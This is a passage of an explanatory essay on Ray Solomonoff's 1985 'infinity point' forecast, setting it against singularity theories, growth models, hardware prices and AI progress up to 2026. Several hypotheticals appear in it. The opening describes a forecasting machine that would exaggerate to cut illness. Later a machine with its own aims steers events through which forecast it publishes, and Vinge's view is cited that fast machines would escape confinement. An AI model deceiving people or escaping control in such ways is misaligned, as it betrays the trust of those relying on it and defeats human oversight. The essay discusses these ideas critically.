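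Solomonoff considered only the choice between correct forecasts, but a false forecast can sometimes do more good. If the ministry matches its campaign to the forecast, a correct forecast of 30% leaves 30% of people ill, while a false forecast of 70% leaves only 10% ill. A machine instructed to minimise illness would therefore exaggerate, which would work until people stopped believing its forecasts. To prevent the exaggeration, the machine's guidelines would need a rule that puts accuracy first.

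### What he left out

Solomonoff was not certain that people would use better predictions wisely, but he ended the essay cheerfully, expecting a future "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past".

Solomonoff did not discuss what aims the machines might have, which is surprising given his 1967 comparison with the ambitious subordinate. He feared bias in their predictions, but only from people who might select the data or frame the question badly. If either of two forecasts would come true once published, a machine with its own aims could steer events by choosing which one to publish, without ever publishing anything false. The British mathematician I. J. Good had raised the question of aims in 1959. He wrote that machines able to design better machines might bring either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving human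 beings (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012).

Good also expected that people would no longer need to work. Solomonoff noted that artificial intelligence would eventually cost less than human intelligence, but he did not consider what would happen to the people whose work it replaced. By his figures, hardware with the power of a human brain would cost about $10,000 by 2025, less than a scientist's yearly pay.

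Solomonoff wrote about what "we" and "mankind" would do with the machines but did not ask who would own them. Many companies and most governments could afford the $10 million a year that leads to the infinity point in his calculation, and the first to spend it could gain a hundred times the research capacity of all human computer scientists. Machines that take in radio and telephone signals would also be useful to a government that wanted to watch its citizens.

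Solomonoff spoke about dangers again in 2006, at a Dartmouth conference marking the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. At the time, he thought the infinity point was probably less than 20 years away. The college newspaper, which Grace Solomonoff quotes, reported that he often thought about a possible dark side of technology that could make weapons easier to produce. In 1985 he had complained that nuclear weapons were expensive and brought no security, whereas weapons that are easy to produce would enable many more people to cause harm. He hoped that people would manage such dangers, and that AI would complement human knowledge and solve problems that people had not been able to solve, such as curing cancer or AIDS.

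## The forecast in singularity thought and against events to 2026

Solomonoff's infinity point belongs to a series of proposals that technical progress might soon become too fast for people to follow. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, a founder of computer science who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress, which seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage supplied the word "singularity" and the idea of a break in history, but it did not explain what would cause the break or mention intelligent machines.

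In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities would cause an "intelligence explosion." Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people could. Good gave no equations, but he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

Solomonoff's process starts from a less remarkable machine than Good's, one only about as able as a human researcher but cheap to copy. He also gave a price and a rate of spending, which together imply a date, so his forecast is easier to check than Good's.

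The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence in a 1983 article, and spread the term with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added to Good's argument that people could not foresee what came afterwards, and that it might include their extinction. He thought competitors would build the machines despite any law against it, and that a machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out of confinement. Without superhuman minds, he wrote, fast progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Solomonoff's worry about a century of inventions in one year is closer to this glut than to Vinge's singularity.

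### Priority and the name

Hall calls Solomonoff's equations "arguably the first formal mathematical model" of the singularity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists older equations that reach infinity at a definite date, but they describe population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to the curve

$$N(t) = \frac{C}{T - t}$$

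where *C* is a constant and *T* is the date at which the population becomes infinite. They put *T* at Friday 13 November 2026. The curve matched centuries of data, but population growth has fallen below it since 1970, and when the day came about 8.3 billion people were alive. Solomonoff's equations are the earliest in Sandberg's survey in which artificial researchers cause the growth, so Hall's claim holds for AI. The population curve is also a warning, because it had far more data behind it than Solomonoff's equations and still failed.

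Hall also thinks the model "very likely" influenced the adoption of the name "singularity", but the dates make this doubtful. Ulam had used the word in print in 1958 and Vinge in 1983, while Solomonoff's essay uses only "infinity point". Vinge's 1993 essay traces the idea to von Neumann and Good, not to Solomonoff. The model may have helped give the word its strict mathematical sense, but Hall offers no evidence for that.

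Dowe places the infinity point between Milestones E and F, loosely treating it as the time when machines become as smart as humans. In Solomonoff's essay it comes about 11 years after F, and by then the research community has already passed a hundred times its starting size. The infinity point might already have arrived by 2026 under Dowe's placement, but it would still be about ten years away under Solomonoff's.

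### How philosophers used the essay

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits Solomonoff with the argument for a "speed explosion". It works like Hall's series of ever shorter doublings, but the machines themselves become faster, and the first doubling takes two years. Chalmers treats this as independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse, but the two could also combine. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would grow beyond any finite level within four years, unless physical limits prevented it.

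But in Solomonoff's equations the number of machines grows, while their speed does not. Chalmers comes closer to this in a footnote, where he writes that Solomonoff's essay also discusses a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. The difference matters because a thousand researchers at normal speed cannot always replace one who works a thousand times as fast. They duplicate each other's work, and they must finish one step before starting another that depends on it.

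In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, whose theory of AI builds on algorithmic probability, asked who would notice the speed explosion. If a simulated society and its whole environment sped up together, its members would see no change, because their clocks would speed up too. People outside would see events become too fast to follow.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, cite Solomonoff for a different argument, that cheap brain-scale hardware will probably lead to human-level software within two decades, and so to human-level AI before 2060. This argument resembles his dollar calculation but not his milestones, which make the date depend on a general theory that cheap hardware does not supply. Chalmers also considered software the main bottleneck, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years.

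### From chips to software

Later modellers disagreed about whether growth would reach infinity. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that it would under many assumptions about how knowledge speeds up computers. According to Sandberg, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that it was hard to justify knowledge growing at a rate more than proportional to its size. He would allow an extra logarithmic factor, because a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size. Growth of that kind outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite. In Kurzweil's model, however, computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate. Sandberg points out that if more knowledge also brought more resources, growth would again become infinite.

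In more recent models, the feedback loop runs through software instead of chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that once AI could do all the work of AI research, it would soon be possible to run orders of magnitude more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones. Because software can improve without new factories, this loop avoids the manufacturing bottlenecks that Hall saw in Solomonoff's.

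Ord sets out a 2026 version by Davidson and colleagues. *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *C* is the amount of computing available, and the amount of research labour is *C* times *A*. Putting this into a standard economic equation for the growth of ideas gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, and λ and β again stand for duplicated work and diminishing returns. With *C* fixed, the condition for infinity is still λ > β. Unlike in Solomonoff's equations, nobody has to buy new machines, because a better program immediately lets every existing computer do more research.

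Small differences between λ and β have large effects. Suppose efficiency is growing sixfold a year when machines take over, about the rate that Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, efficiency reaches infinity after 2.8 years. Over the same period, it rises about 150-fold if the two are equal and 32-fold if λ is 0.2 below β. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are too rough to distinguish cases so near the borderline. But even a 32-fold gain in under three years would be very fast, so whether efficiency reaches infinity matters less than it seems.

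Ord also notes that this models cheaper research labour, not greater intelligence. Much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Progress might stall on problems without such a check, however efficient the software became.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Solomonoff's equations leave this source out. But Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which counts against models in which research accelerates rapidly while computing stays fixed.

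### Prices and spending since 1985

Solomonoff made two large errors about hardware, and they roughly cancelled out. He guessed that computing power equal to a brain's cost $10 million in 1985. Hall put the requirement at 100 trillion operations a second, which he estimated would cost $1 million in 2013. Hall also calculated that computing had become 152,000 times cheaper between 1985 and about 2011, when he wrote. On these figures, a brain-equivalent machine would have cost more than $150 billion in 1985, so Solomonoff's guess was at least 15,000 times too low. In his afterthought, Solomonoff had suspected an error of only 3 to 10 times.

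Prices then fell much faster than he expected. They dropped 152,000-fold in 26 years, halving about every 18 months. At his rate of four years per halving, they would have fallen only about 90-fold. The pace later slowed. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, 2023) found that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every 2.1 years.

In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card that performs about 105 trillion operations a second. US consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so the card costs less than $700 in 1985 money. Solomonoff's figures imply a price of $10,000 for a brain-equivalent machine in 2025. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and the two prices would be close if the true figure were ten times Hall's estimate. With either estimate, hardware was cheap enough by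 2025 for Solomonoff's forecast.

Solomonoff's assumed spending of $10 million a year, about $30 million in today's money, was far too low. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI alone had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. At Solomonoff's 2025 price for machines, this raises *R* from 0.1 to about 17, and his equations then reach infinity after about 15 months instead of 11 years. That is too fast, because most of OpenAI's money paid for experiments, whereas his equations assume that all of it buys machine researchers who need no computing for experiments.

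### Working AI before a theory

Solomonoff's worst mistake was the order of his milestones. He expected a general theory of problem solving (Milestone B) to come before the rest. In 2013 Hall moved B towards the end of the sequence. He expected researchers to build working AI by experiment before they had a proper theory, just as engineers had built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the basic principles of thermodynamics. Hall also treated self-improvement (C) and reading (D) as parts of one achievement, since most of what people learn comes from other people.

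Hall proposed new stages of his own:

| Hall's stage | His date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A program learns from human writing | 2010s, or possibly the 2020s | Reached |
| Investors put large sums into AI | after the first stage | Reached |
| Programs work as productive scientists, engineers, doctors and lawyers | within a further decade | Partly reached |
| Manufacturing capacity can grow as fast as computing has | about 2030 | Not reached |
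| The economy grows by 70% to 100% a year | 2030s or 2040s | Not reached |

Solomonoff was right about the theory. By his test, a theory of AI should let researchers predict how well a given design will perform. Kaplan and colleagues took a first step toward this in 2020 with scaling laws, which predict how a language model's errors in predicting text decrease as its size, training data and computing increase. But these laws were found by measurement, and they do not show which problems a model will be able to solve.

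Milestone D therefore arrived without B. Language models learn to read by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and predicting the next symbol was the central problem in Solomonoff's own theory. He was right that learning would be essential, but the models did not need to progress from simple sentences to hard ones. Unlike a human reader, a model still usually retains nothing from a new document after the session ends, unless its users save notes for it. Ord mentions continual learning among the skills that a widely used measure of AI progress does not test.

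### Milestones C, E, F and G

Evidence on Milestone C, self-improvement, comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), in which the evaluation group METR used the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

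Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested a narrower skill in *TasteVal*. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. They found that the model used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. This skill matters more when computing for experiments is scarce.

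Together these results are good evidence that AI has reached Milestone C, though not in the way Lenat attempted with Eurisko. Today's models mostly help people build their successors and do not rewrite themselves. Hall had expected something like this. He suspected that a single human-level machine would be too small to improve itself indefinitely, and that indefinite improvement would take something closer to a whole research community. He cited isolated human societies, such as Aboriginal Tasmania, which had tended to lose technologies instead of inventing new ones.

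The evidence for Milestone E, near-human problem solving, is strongest in mathematics and programming. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Researchers had worked on the problem for decades, and many had expected the exponent to be 2. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes AIs as similarly strong on very large software projects.

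Computers can do much of the checking in mathematics and programming. AI performance is less consistent on work that people have to judge. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had done at least as well as a human professional on 41.3% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Machines have therefore reached Milestone E in mathematics and programming, but not in every field Solomonoff named.

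One test for Milestone F, based on his equations, is whether the pace of progress has doubled. That would mean *c* = 2, with machines contributing as much as the humans. In his dollar calculation this happens in 2030. On a generous reading, METR's estimate would put Anthropic near that level already. However, METR attributes most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI, and it measured progress on well-specified tasks at one company, whereas Milestone F requires the capacity of the whole computer science community. Nothing yet comes close to Milestone G.

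### The 2006 deadline

In the abstract of a later talk, *Machine Learning – Past and Future*, Solomonoff wrote that he would be "much surprised" if the singularity took as long as 20 years. His website dates the abstract 2003, but Hall cites the talk as given at the Dartmouth anniversary conference in July 2006. The abstract's remark about "the next 50 years of A.I." fits that occasion, so 2006 is more likely. Counted from then, the 20 years ended in July 2026 without a singularity.

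Solomonoff also wrote that the approach to the infinity point would begin with AI contributing significantly to shortening the time computing costs took to halve, then about 18 months. That halving time has since grown longer, but METR estimates that AI is now speeding up software research, which is close to what he described.

In 2006, Solomonoff believed that researchers already understood machine learning well enough for this to happen. But he thought feedforward neural networks, the family that today's language models come from, were severely limited because they did not use recursion, which feeds results back into the same procedure. Language models partly overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps and using them as input.

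By 2006 Solomonoff had also moved closer to Vinge's view of what would follow the singularity. In 1985 he had expected the machines of Milestone G to give people better forecasts of their future, but now he compared predicting events after the singularity to guessing what the universe was like before the Big Bang.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters in late 2026 still disagree by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

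The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He had argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that extra researchers cannot make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Solomonoff's date of 2036 falls between the two forecasts, but his equations do not account for such a shortage.
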